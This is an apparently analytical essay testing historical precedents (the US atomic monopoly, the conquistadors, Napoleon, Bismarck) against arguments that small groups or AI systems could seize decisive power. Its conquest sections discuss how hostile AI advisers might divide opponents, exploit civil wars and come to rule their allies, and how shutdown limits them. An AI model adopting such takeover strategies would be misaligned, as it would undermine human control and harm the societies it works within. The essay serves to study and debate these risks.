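From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States had the atomic bomb and its main rival, the Soviet Union, did not. President Truman expected a great geopolitical advantage, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, but did not foresee how strongly Stalin would react. Stalin assumed the Americans would try to threaten him and told his diplomats to show that they could not be intimidated. They took a hard line on Berlin and Eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union, still without a bomb, blockaded Berlin in mid-1948.

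The threat was weak partly because the United States had so few bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Holloway considers the numbers up to 1948 far too small to seriously threaten a country as large as the Soviet Union. Fuchs had also told the Soviets that the stockpile was small. Most Americans did not know its size. In a 1949 speech described in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

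The United States could have built a larger stockpile. By the end of 1945, Hanford could make enough plutonium for a new bomb about every ten days, or some 36 a year, but the United States built only 7 bombs in 1946 and 4 in 1947. Wellerstein describes how the organisation Groves had built decayed after the war, while workers left and Congress dithered over its future. A hostile group determined to win would probably not have let its weapons industry run down, so it could have gained more from a monopoly than the United States did in these years.

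American leaders also chose not to use their bombs against the Soviet Union. According to Gilbert's *Preempt or Prevent*, senior civilian and military strategists considered, as early as the late 1940s, attacking the country before it had nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war, though *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that he aimed to prevent one. Holloway found that Western officials talked of the bomb as a "master card" in negotiations but never worked out a clear strategy for winning concessions with it.

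Von Neumann favored attacking the Soviet Union immediately. Bernstein (2010) quotes him as saying that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they proposed five o'clock, he would ask "why not one o'clock?" He said this in 1950, after the American monopoly on the bomb had ended, and for all his brilliance he did not get the war he wanted. Bernstein adds that in 1946 von Neumann had applied for a patent on a hydrogen bomb idea with Fuchs, a Soviet spy, and so had unknowingly shared his work with the Soviet side.

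Truman's government was firmly against preventive war. When an air force general, Orvil Anderson, publicly proposed one in 1950, his superiors suspended him, and Time's *Background For War* reports that Truman had silenced official discussion of the subject. AI specialists might have no one like Truman to restrain them, but they would still face the same problem of timing as the United States, whose stockpile reached the hundreds only as the Soviet Union was getting its first bomb. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) finds the same pattern in later decades, when the Soviet Union matched every American technical lead before the United States could take advantage of it.

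The bomb may have made Stalin more cautious, though nobody can check what he would have done without it. But a four-year lead in atomic weapons did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, which is a problem for Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of months could be decisive. He would reply that rapidly improving AI could achieve far more in a few months than the United States did in those four years. That depends on whether the AI could also mass-produce its new weapons in that time.

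### Genius or industry

| Project | Leading physicists | Sound concept of a bomb | Industrial programme | First test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | From 1941, with British help | From 1942 | July 1945 |
| Germany | Yes | Disputed | None | None |
| Soviet Union | Yes | By 1945, partly from spies | From August 1945 | August 1949 |

This history can be read as showing that genius was a necessary input, even though it accounted for little of the spending. Los Alamos took 4% of the money, but the other 96% would not have produced a bomb without a working design. The memorandum by Frisch and Peierls cost almost nothing, and Popp and colleagues regard the lack of anything like it as the greatest obstacle to a German bomb.

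The other reading is that industry decided the outcome. All three countries had first-rate physicists, so their presence can't explain why only two got a bomb. The two that succeeded put hundreds of thousands of people to work on it. Three cases are very few, and Germany may have lacked the concept as well as the factories. Still, industry is the better guide to when each bomb arrived, especially in the Soviet case, where the work took four years despite plentiful stolen knowledge.

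Defenders of the many-geniuses argument can reasonably reply that designing factories, choosing contractors and scheduling construction are skills too, and that AI specialists could be better at them than Groves was. The Manhattan Project left a lot of room for improvement. Oak Ridge took 63% of the money and had produced enough uranium for only one bomb by mid-August 1945, while Hanford cost a third as much and could soon supply plutonium for several bombs a month. Planners who knew in advance that plutonium would work could have skipped most of Oak Ridge and saved about half the cost of the project.

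The saving in time would have been smaller. Land purchases at Hanford began in February 1943, and its first plutonium was ready about two years later. Better planners could have shortened that, and the money and workers from Oak Ridge would have helped, but someone still had to clear the site, pour the concrete and run the reactors. The case on laboratories and factories covers how far AI can shorten such work today. The atomic bomb is a poor guide to weapons that need hardly any industry, such as software for attacking computers.

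Secrecy is a more worrying part of the precedent. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the project's plants, payroll and workforce to those of the entire American car industry, yet most of the public first heard of it when Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Groves's wife and children did not know what he was working on. A group of AI specialists might likewise employ many people who did not know what they were helping to build.

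But Groves needed more than skill to get his factories built. He had the president's backing, ample money from the Treasury, some of America's largest corporations as contractors, and the power to recruit the scientists and engineers he needed. AI specialists could draw up a better plan than his and still have nobody to carry it out. They would need similar support from a government or company, which would have its own aims.

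## Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque: small forces that defeated empires

Small groups have sometimes persuaded much larger ones to fight for them, then ruled both their allies and their enemies. Between 1506 and 1533, Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca capital in the Andes, and Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. None of them started with more than about a thousand European soldiers. In a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that these conquests make an AI takeover more plausible, because the conquerors were only somewhat more capable than the people they defeated.

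### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo was answering a claim he had heard from people including the AI risk researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, that nobody can take over the world without having more power than everyone else combined. Anyone who tried would therefore have to start out as a great power, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. He calls a related claim the "China argument": China is far more capable than any single person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be vastly more capable than any single person to do it. Bostrom's definition of a superpower sets a similar standard.

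According to Kokotajlo, the conquistadors succeeded despite four handicaps. They had a tiny fraction of the world's resources. Their technology and their skill at diplomacy and strategy were only slightly better than their opponents'. They knew very little about the places they were invading. They were also fighting one another. Cortés had sailed in defiance of the governor of Cuba and had to defeat the force that came to arrest him. Pizarro fought a civil war against other Spaniards during the conquest of Peru, and Albuquerque took Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival.

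Kokotajlo accepts that technology was important but doubts that it explains everything. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, and the training to use it expertly, would have conquered Mexico without him, even though they would have known the country far better. He also finds it unlikely that one small region of Europe happened to produce so many exceptional commanders at once. He attributes the conquerors' success to "strategic and diplomatic cunning" that came mostly from experience. The Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts around Africa, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, while the rulers the conquerors attacked had never dealt with anyone like them.

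If that is right, an AI takeover might not require any new physical technology. Kokotajlo suggests that better software for drones, missile defence, hacking, military intelligence and propaganda could be enough. He also suggests picturing a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, rather than the usual war between humans and robots. In this scenario, the side with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers.

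### The three conquests

Most of the figures below are Kokotajlo's. The population of the Inca empire comes from Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500 at the landing | 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Opponent | Aztec empire, several million people | Inca empire, 8–10 million people | Port cities and the states behind them |
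| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 warriors by the final siege | Some Inca generals and their forces | Rivals of the local rulers |
| Time taken | April 1519 to August 1521 | About a year to take the capital, 40 to end resistance | About seven years |

Cortés marched inland in the summer of 1519 and fought the army of Tlaxcala, a city-state that the Aztecs had failed to conquer, and the Tlaxcalans then became his allies. In November the emperor Moctezuma let him into Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, an island city of more than 200,000 people. When the expedition sent to arrest Cortés landed the next spring, he defeated it and took its survivors into his army. The people of Tenochtitlan rebelled soon afterwards, and the Spaniards fled the city at night with heavy losses. Smallpox spread through Mexico while Cortés gathered allies for a second attack, and the capital fell after a siege of about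 three months.

Pizarro reached the Inca town of Cajamarca in November 1532, just after the emperor Atahualpa had beaten his brother in a civil war. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* describes how 168 Spaniards ambushed Atahualpa in the town square and massacred his guards. Time's *Guns, Germs and Steel by Jared Diamond* (2011) puts the odds at 476 Incas to each Spaniard, or about 80,000 men, while Wiener (2019), in *The Last Days of the Incas (Kim MacQuarrie)*, puts them at 200 to one. Pizarro held Atahualpa for eight months, collected a roomful of gold as ransom, and killed him. The Spaniards then set up Manco Inca as a puppet emperor, but he escaped and rebelled. He destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco, the capital. His successors held out in the mountains until 1572.

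Albuquerque's aim was more limited. In 1506 he helped the king of Portugal plan the capture of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, so that nobody else could trade there freely. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. His opponents had gunpowder and sometimes more cannon than he did, but he had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro. His attack on Aden, the port that guards the entrance to the Red Sea, failed in 1513, so Kokotajlo overstates his success in saying that he had completed the plan by that year.

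### How much disease explains

Matthew Barnett, who has also written about AI risk, objected that epidemic disease was the main reason for the Spanish victories. Smallpox spread overland from Spanish settlements and reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor Huayna Capac in about 1526 and then his chosen heir, which led to the civil war between Atahualpa and his brother. Barnett cited an estimate that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. He also pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century. If Barnett is right, the conquests are mainly a warning about pandemics, including ones an AI might create.

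Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. He also argued that even a 90% fall in population would have left the Spaniards vastly outnumbered. A force facing a society 10,000 times its size would instead face one 1,000 times its size, and its victory would still be remarkable. Smallpox reached Mexico only with the expedition sent to arrest Cortés, after he had won over the Tlaxcalans and spent months in the capital. It killed his allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo thought that if disease kept Europeans out of Africa, their failure there is not evidence against the power of technology and cunning.

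Barnett didn't accept that power falls in proportion to population, because when most of a country's people die, its chain of command may collapse, leaving the survivors unable to act together. This is the main point on which he and Kokotajlo disagree, and it matters more for Peru than for Mexico. Kokotajlo added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion, but withdrew it after reading three long history books.

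The timing in Mexico supports Kokotajlo, at least up to the final siege. His Indian Ocean example is less convincing, because capturing ports with superior ships is a much smaller feat than overthrowing an empire. Peru is Barnett's best case, since the epidemic probably caused the civil war that gave Pizarro his opening. But civil wars often start without an epidemic, and a hostile group of AI systems could exploit a civil war whatever its cause.

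### Indigenous allies and their aims

The historian Matthew Restall calls it a myth that 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire. In *Native conquistadors*, Carballo (2021) considers the conquest impossible without native allies. The Tlaxcalans provided tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, local knowledge and a safe place to recover after the Spaniards fled Tenochtitlan. By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that besieged the city.

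The allies had their own reasons for fighting. City-states in the region usually ruled one another indirectly, with the winner collecting tribute and leaving the loser's politics and religion alone. Carballo thinks the allies therefore expected a very different result from the one they got. The Tlaxcalans did keep partial self-government for the rest of the century, and they fought alongside the Spaniards in later wars, from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States.

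Restall gives the Tlaxcalans an even larger role in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018). According to a review by the historian Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra, Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans chose the route to Tenochtitlan and planned a massacre along it at Cholula, which had recently left their alliance to join the Aztecs. He sees the final siege as a war between local factions, in which leading families from Texcoco changed sides. Restall regards Cortés as a mediocrity whose later expeditions to Honduras and California went badly. If he is right, much of the cunning that Kokotajlo credits to Cortés belonged to the Tlaxcalans.

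The historian Camilla Townsend argues in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that Spanish technology persuaded Cortés's allies to stay with him. Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before the Tlaxcalans made peace, so the alliance began partly as a way to stop the attacks. Other towns joined or left him depending on how strong he looked. During the siege, the Aztecs captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards, and many of the allies went home. Townsend points out that in Cortés's own account they returned just after news that another ship had brought gunpowder and crossbows. Historians have usually attributed their return to the failure of an Aztec prophecy of victory within eight days.

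In Peru, too, many people were willing to fight the ruling power. Lakeman estimates that only about 100,000 ethnic Incas ruled the whole empire, roughly 1% of its population. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight recent books, mentions that thousands of warriors from the Cañari, a subject people, marched with the conquistador Sebastián de Belalcázar.

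### How large the technological gap was

Bret Devereaux, a military historian, disagrees with Kokotajlo about how evenly matched the two sides were. In his blog series *Collections* (ACOUP, 2021), he puts Native American armies thousands of years behind those of farming societies in Europe, Asia and Africa. He argues that the important advantages were mostly old ones, such as steel, horses and tightly disciplined infantry. He thinks almost any of them would probably have been overwhelming on its own, and that a Roman legion could have done much the same if it could have crossed the Atlantic. He also describes Portuguese warships as "functionally unbeatable" by any other ships in the Indian Ocean.

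The fighting in Mexico mostly supports Devereaux. According to Townsend, groups of 200 Spaniards could hold off huge numbers of enemies on open ground. Aztec archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spanish gunner, but their arrows rarely got through metal armour. Cortés recorded no deaths among his men until several weeks into the campaign to retake Tenochtitlan.

The advantage was much smaller in narrow places. Aztec forces killed between 400 and 600 Spaniards on the causeways out of Tenochtitlan, and at least two ambushes in gorges each killed more than forty. The Tlaxcalans put Cortés on the defensive in their first battles. Their quilted cotton armour absorbed blows so well that many Spaniards later adopted it, according to HistoryNet.

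Kokotajlo replied that he already regarded technology as the main factor, and asked again whether 500 local warriors with the same equipment would have done as well as Cortés. Perhaps they wouldn't have, but this doesn't show that cunning made the difference, because they would also have lacked supplies from overseas. Townsend counts seven ships that arrived with men and supplies in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521. Cortés lost about as many men in the flight from Tenochtitlan as he had first landed with, yet he had around 900 for the siege. Local warriors would also have belonged to one side in the region's old quarrels, and nobody would have expected a distant empire to send more of them soon.

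Kokotajlo tested his explanation in a follow-up post, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He wrote down predictions, most with probabilities, then read William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories of the two conquests and scored the results. He concluded that Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. They let Pizarro past their forts, met him unarmed, and then obeyed their captive emperor while the Spaniards stalled. It remained unclear whether the Aztecs were worse at diplomacy than Cortés.

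Prescott is a poor judge of this question. Dyck treats Prescott's books as the model for an older kind of history, in which brave and resourceful Europeans act and everyone else reacts. Kokotajlo's estimate of Cortés's chances, for example, depends partly on Cortés having ruled Mexico for months before smallpox arrived. Townsend doubts that he did. Cortés claimed to have arrested Moctezuma about a week after entering the city, but she thinks the arrest happened in April 1520, when a larger Spanish force was coming for Cortés and he was desperate. He had a legal motive to claim the earlier date. The king could annex only lands that submitted willingly or that he won in a just war, so Cortés needed to show that Moctezuma had submitted before his people rebelled.

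The evidence about Pizarro is stronger, but it mostly concerns experience and information. Kokotajlo assumes that superior intelligence could give an AI the same benefits. This is partly plausible, because an AI could read every surviving account of every conquest. But the people it tried to conquer could read them too, and would know far more about AI than Atahualpa knew about Spain.

### The expeditions that failed

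Choosing only successful conquerors can make conquest look easier than it was, but Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his three. He notes that they came from the same part of Europe within a few years of one another, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He had never heard of Albuquerque when he began the essay, but after reading about Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that there would be a similar story from around that time, and found one. This is some evidence that their successes were not isolated flukes, but a search for another success would not turn up the expeditions that failed.

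A later essay, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, has the same weakness. It adds the Normans, the Manchu conquerors of China and the British East India Company to a list of precedents for takeover by a superintelligence. Nearly everyone on the list won, so it shows that small groups can take over large societies but not how often they fail.

Many such ventures failed. Pedro de Alvarado had served under Cortés in Mexico, so he had the same weapons and much of the same experience. In 1534 he led an expedition to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. According to Dyck, it made a disastrous crossing of the snowbound Andes, then found that another conquistador had already founded a Spanish city at Quito. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel people allied with Alvarado but later rose against the Spaniards twice. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 but had lost it by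 1556.

A commenter on *Predictions questions about conquistadors* said that the Spaniards had much less success against the Maya, and that the Portuguese achieved little in Japan and even less in China. The commenter thought the Maya were more resilient because they were already fragmented. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697, more than 170 years after the fall of Tenochtitlan. An empire with resentful subjects and one powerful ruler seems to have been easier to conquer than a collection of small states, because an invader could recruit the subjects and capture the ruler. The modern world has many hostile governments that a group of AI specialists could play off against one another, but no single ruler whose capture would paralyse them all.

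### Opponents who learned

The Aztecs reacted quickly. Townsend describes how Moctezuma had the coast watched after a Spanish ship appeared in 1517. When Cortés landed, court painters recorded the number of his men, horses and ships, and messengers reported his progress towards the capital. But Moctezuma could not find out where the strangers came from or how many more would follow. The Spaniards' information travelled much further. By July 1520, a year before Tenochtitlan fell, the artist Albrecht Dürer was admiring Aztec treasures at an exhibition in Brussels.

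Aztec warriors also adapted their tactics. They made extra-long spears for fighting horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags so gunners could not aim at them, and lured two Spanish boats into shallow water. But they could not make gunpowder, so when they captured a cannon, they could only sink it in the lake.

Manco Inca had a better chance to learn, because he had fought beside the Spaniards before he rebelled. According to HistoryNet, his general Villac Umu urged him to attack Cuzco at once, but Manco knew what Spanish weapons and cavalry could do and waited until all his contingents had arrived. The attack still failed. By then the Spaniards held the capital and had allies, so Manco had to drive out an enemy that Atahualpa could have stopped in the mountains.

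Japan had more warning. It was largely closed to foreigners when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships in 1853 to demand access to its ports. But its government had followed events abroad through Dutch and Chinese visitors to Nagasaki, and the Dutch had told it that Perry was coming. Kokotajlo thinks this helps explain why Japan could modernise and avoid conquest. Before checking, he correctly guessed that Japan's ruler had kept well away from Perry, unlike Moctezuma and Atahualpa, who met the Spanish in person.

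Kokotajlo doesn't rely heavily on this explanation, and suggests Japanese unity or American restraint may have been more important. Perry wanted access to ports, a demand much easier to survive than an attempt to seize the whole country. Kokotajlo also says Japan modernised without a change of regime, but the government that negotiated with Perry fell in 1868. Even so, the Japanese had decades to buy foreign weapons, hire foreign experts and build their own factories, while the Aztecs lost their capital four years after the first sighting of a Spanish ship.

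### Whether a conqueror must outweigh everyone else

Kokotajlo is right that a conqueror doesn't have to begin with more power than everyone else combined. Cortés landed with about 500 men, and two and a half years later he held the capital of an empire of millions. But the army that took the city was large, and Cortés could lead the stronger side without providing most of its strength. On Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors besieged 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The attackers may have had anywhere from about a quarter as many men as the defenders to two and a half times as many, before counting the advantage of the Spaniards' weapons.

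A hostile group of AI systems could therefore be dangerous before it had its own army, because it could win by dividing its opponents and joining one side. The conquests are much weaker evidence that skill alone would be enough. Cortés had steel, horses and ships, Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war, and Albuquerque had the best warships in the Indian Ocean. AI specialists would still have to obtain weapons, which European industry had already made for the conquerors.

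After helping their allies win the war, the AI advisers would still have to gain power over them. Kokotajlo says only that the advisers have "somehow" become the rulers by the end. The Spaniards came to rule their allies by breaking their treaties with them. Those allies could not make steel or gunpowder and had no ships to cross the Atlantic, and epidemics kept killing the native population. AI advisers would be in a similar position to the Spaniards if their allies could no longer run their armies and economies without them. But allies who still controlled the power stations and data centres could switch the advisers off, a kind of power the Tlaxcalans never had over Cortés.

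## Napoleon and Bismarck: what one exceptional leader can do

Napoleon Bonaparte ruled France from 1799 to 1814 and briefly again in 1815. Otto von Bismarck directed the foreign policy of Prussia, and then of the German Empire, from 1862 to 1890. People cite Napoleon's strategy and Bismarck's diplomacy as proof that one exceptional mind can outweigh great resources. Napoleon defeated every great power on the European mainland before they combined to defeat him. Bismarck united Germany through three short wars, then kept France without a major ally for almost twenty years. His successors lost that advantage within four years of his dismissal.

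### Napoleon's victories

Napoleon mostly fought his enemies one or two at a time. He beat Austria at Marengo in 1800, Austria and Russia at Austerlitz in 1805, Prussia at Jena in 1806 and Russia at Friedland in 1807. Like the conquistadors, he also did much of his fighting with other people's troops. *Butcher's Bills* (Hickman, 2023) points out that most of the states France defeated became its allies or clients, and many supplied soldiers for its later wars. Italy alone provided more than 400,000 between 1797 and 1814.

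The coalitions against Napoleon also made his job easier. Their generals often made decisions by consensus, and each had reason to spare his own country's troops. He supposedly said that if he had to fight, he would rather fight a coalition.

But Napoleon started with advantages. France had about 30 million people in 1800, 1.5 times as many as Germany, and had been conscripting soldiers on a huge scale since 1793. CCCOnline's *Military Strategy*, a textbook chapter, counts only eight defeats in his sixty battles and gives conscription part of the credit. *Napoleon as a military commander* argues that he invented no new way of fighting and excelled at handling the kind of army that already existed. His opponents could therefore adopt the same kind of army, though they couldn't copy his skill in using it.

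### How his opponents answered

After its defeat at Jena, Prussia abolished serfdom, opened closed professions to talented people and trained its officers more professionally. It introduced conscription in 1813. By 1808, most European armies had light infantry, usually organised on the French model.

Russia defeated Napoleon without matching his skill. When he invaded in 1812 with about 600,000 men, General Barclay de Tolly advised the Tsar not to risk the Russian army of 400,000 in a decisive battle. The Russians retreated, destroyed food and shelter, and attacked the French supply lines. Hickman reports that one of Napoleon's German divisions shrank from 16,000 men to 1,456 by early September, and that Napoleon had only 95,000 troops when he occupied Moscow. He won Borodino, the one great battle of the advance, but lost the war. History Today calls the invasion the biggest single factor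 in his downfall.

In July 1813 the Tsar, the King of Prussia and the Crown Prince of Sweden met at Trachenberg, in Silesia, to plan the next campaign. The Swedish prince, Bernadotte, had been one of Napoleon's own marshals. According to History of War's *Trachenberg Plan, 12 July 1813*, the plan originally called for three allied armies to advance on Napoleon's main force and attack its communications. Austria, which was about to join the coalition, did not want to risk a battle against Napoleon himself and insisted on a more cautious rule. Any army that met him in person would retreat while the other two advanced, and the allies would attack his marshals instead.

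Within about a week in August 1813, the allies beat Napoleon's subordinates at Grossbeeren, the Katzbach and Kulm. Napoleon won at Dresden in the same week, after the main allied army took the kind of risk the plan was meant to prevent. Rickard (2017), in *War of Liberation 1813*, describes him repeatedly dashing east in failed attempts to rescue Marshal Macdonald. In October all three allied armies closed in on Leipzig and defeated him there, in the only battle he personally lost that year. By then they had worn down his army and could outnumber it, so they had abandoned their rule of avoiding him.

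Napoleon made his enemies' task easier. *Napoleon's Gamble in North Germany, 1813* criticises him for repeatedly sending large forces under ineffective commanders to capture Berlin instead of concentrating against the main enemy army.

None of the allied planners had a reputation like Napoleon's, but several good ones worked together. According to *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare*, a volume of military history papers, the best military minds of all three major powers contributed to the plan, including the Prussian general Scharnhorst, who was dying. They needed a rule simple enough for less gifted generals to follow, rather than a way to outthink Napoleon on the battlefield.

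### How much a commander matters

The historian Cathal Nolan argues that generals matter far less than traditional military history suggests. He accepts that a superior general can win a battle or a campaign, but does not accept that such generals deliver victory in long wars between modern nations and coalitions. Napoleon's career fits this argument well. The historian Heuser, in *Who Won at Waterloo?*, finds it odd that later strategists took Napoleon as their model, given that he lost at Leipzig and Waterloo and his empire disappeared.

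Napoleon's record in individual battles is still extraordinary. Ethan Arsht ranked generals using a statistic adapted from baseball, which estimates how many more battles each one won than a replacement would have. Big Board Gaming's *Best General?* reports that Napoleon won 38 of 43 battles and scored 16.7, while Julius Caesar came second with 7.4. The score is a total, so it favours generals who fought often, and no one else on the list fought more than 27 battles.

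Luck can make ordinary commanders look like geniuses. *Theory of aces*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, tells a story in which General Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, told the physicist Enrico Fermi that a great general was one who had won five battles in a row, and that about three in every hundred generals were great. Fermi pointed out that if every battle were a coin toss, 1 general in 32, or about three in every hundred, would win five in a row.

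Napoleon won 38 of 43 battles, a record that luck alone can't explain. If the battles had all been evenly matched, the chance of winning at least 38 would have been about 1 in 8 million. But many of them were probably not evenly matched. If a merely competent general with the same army had a 75% chance of winning each battle, that general would do at least as well as Napoleon about 1 time in 40. How exceptional Napoleon appears therefore depends largely on how strong one assumes his army was.

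Simkin and Roychowdhury found the same problem with German fighter pilots in the First World War. The most famous, Manfred von Richthofen, had 80 victories. German pilots recorded 6,759 victories and 810 defeats in total, a win rate of about 89%. If every pilot had won at that rate, there would have been a 29% chance that at least one of the 2,894 pilots would reach 80 victories by luck. A fuller estimate puts Richthofen in about the top 27% for skill, which is good but hardly superhuman.

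Generals also choose when to fight. *Rulers and Generals*, a theoretical study, argues that generals who don't fear severe punishment after losing their command will seek a decisive battle only when the odds look good. The battles they fight are therefore easier to win than randomly chosen ones. Napoleon had unusual freedom to choose because he was his own ruler, but the Trachenberg Plan took much of that freedom away.

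Two statistical studies try to separate Napoleon's contribution from that of his army. Hickman analysed 945 engagements, including small ones, between France and its enemies from 1792 to 1815, and allowed for the size of the armies, the region and the number of national armies present. The French won 47% of the engagements. Having Napoleon in command multiplied the odds of a better result by about five (plausible range 2.7 to 9.4), so an army with an even chance of winning would have about an 83% chance under him. Larger numbers also helped. But Hickman could not measure troop quality, and Napoleon may have kept the best troops for himself.

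*The Emperor on the Battlefield* (Lotzin, 2013) tested the Duke of Wellington's remark that Napoleon's presence on the field was worth 40,000 men. Hickman reports that, across 158 major battles, Napoleon's presence doubled the French odds of winning for every 17,000 French soldiers present, so with 34,000 soldiers the odds would be four times as good. This relationship can't hold for very large armies. With 170,000 men, Napoleon would improve the odds about a thousandfold, but he lost at Leipzig with more men than that.

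Wellington's estimate of how many men Napoleon was worth rested more on Napoleon's authority than on his tactics. According to Weapons and Warfare, Wellington explained in 1836 that Napoleon was the sovereign of his country as well as the chief of its army. A general with the same talent but less authority would have been worth fewer men. AI specialists would also lack that authority unless someone gave them command.

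The American Civil War provides evidence about less famous commanders. PoliSciData's *Competence Boosts Union Success, Loyalty Fuels Confederate Victories in Civil War Battles* summarises a study of more than 250 battles, which found that competent commanders significantly improved the Union's results. Dippel and Ferrara (2023), in *What makes Effective Leaders?*, used records of all 2.2 million Union soldiers to study how well officers kept their men from deserting. Captains, who each led about 100 men, made the biggest difference. Dippel and Ferrara measured each captain's ability during weeks without fighting, then looked at desertions around 19 decisive battles. Desertion was 42% lower under captains of above-median ability than under the rest. The study did not measure strategic skill, but it suggests that an army needs many good leaders at low levels as well as one brilliant leader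 at the top.

### Bismarck's limited wars

When Bismarck became Prussia's chief minister in 1862, Germany consisted of several dozen states, and Austria had the most influence over them. He fought three wars, and no great power sided with Prussia's opponent in any of them. He fought Denmark in 1864 with Austria as his ally, then Austria in 1866 with Italy as his ally, while France stayed neutral. Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks, and Bismarck persuaded his king not to take any Austrian territory, so that Austria would have less reason to seek revenge. In 1870 he edited a telegram to provoke France into declaring war, which made France look like the aggressor and brought the southern German states in on Prussia's side. The German Empire followed in January 1871.

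None of this would have worked without the Prussian army, which was among the best in Europe. Bismarck's skill lay in making sure it never had to fight two great powers at once.

Bismarck also knew when to stop. Classics of Strategy argues that he understood the other powers would never tolerate German domination of Europe. If Germany had tried to dominate Europe after 1871, it would probably have lost, and Bismarck would have lost power. Even a victory would probably have put the generals in charge instead of him.

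Germany's annexation of Alsace and part of Lorraine gave France a lasting grievance, so Bismarck spent the next two decades keeping France away from possible allies. The agreements before and after his dismissal in March 1890 show how completely the situation changed:

| Year | Agreement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1873 | Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia form the League of the Three Emperors | France has no ally in the east |
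| 1879 | Germany and Austria-Hungary sign the Dual Alliance | Each will help the other against Russia |
| 1882 | Italy joins them in the Triple Alliance | France loses another possible ally |
| 1887 | Germany and Russia sign the secret Reinsurance Treaty | Russia will stay neutral if France attacks Germany |
| 1890 | Germany lets the Reinsurance Treaty lapse | Russia is free to look elsewhere |
| 1894 | France and Russia form an alliance | Germany faces enemies on two sides |
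| 1904 | Britain and France settle their colonial disputes | Britain moves closer to France |
| 1907 | Britain and Russia settle theirs | All three of Germany's 1914 opponents are on good terms |

The young emperor Wilhelm II wanted to rule for himself, so he dismissed Bismarck. Russia wanted to renew the Reinsurance Treaty, but the new chancellor, Leo von Caprivi, and his advisers considered it too complicated and hard to reconcile with Germany's promises to Austria-Hungary. Time's *Kissinger* notes that Germany blundered into disaster only after Bismarck had lost power. The American statesman and historian Henry Kissinger admired Bismarck but, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Kissinger's debt to Bismarck*, saw Bismarck's career as a cautionary tale that ended in failure.

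Bismarck's successors were only partly to blame for Germany's break with Russia. Russia and Austria-Hungary were rivals in the Balkans, so Germany could not have stayed on good terms with both indefinitely. Bismarck himself had damaged relations in 1887 by discouraging German lending to Russia, which then borrowed from France. If he had stayed in office, the Reinsurance Treaty would probably have lasted longer, but nobody can say whether it would have lasted until 1914.

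### What happens when a national leader dies

Napoleon and Bismarck are famous because they succeeded, so they can't show how much leaders usually matter. Comparing ordinary leaders is difficult too, because a bad economy can bring down a government, and the new leader may then get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of those deaths was unrelated to the economy.

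They collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and found 57 suitable deaths. They left out assassinations, which might have had economic causes. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before it with growth in the five years after it, and asked whether the change was larger than that country's normal fluctuations would produce. Growth could change in either direction, because a dead leader might have been better or worse than the next one. The size of the leader's effect is

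√(*σ*²(*J* − 1) ÷ (*T*(1 − *ρ*)))

where *σ* is the normal year-to-year variation in growth, *T* is the number of years on each side of the death, and *ρ* is how similar successive leaders tend to be. *J* compares the variance of the actual changes with the variance that chance alone would produce, so it would be about 1 if leaders made no difference. Jones and Olken found a *J* of 1.31. With *σ* at 6 percentage points, *T* at 5 and *ρ* at 0, the effect is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year for a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about 84% of leaders).

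The effect was 2.1 points in autocracies, with no detectable effect in democracies. It was strongest for autocrats without political parties or a legislature to restrain them. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% a year after he died. This example shows that the study measures the harm leaders do as well as the good, and wrecking an economy may take less talent than improving one.

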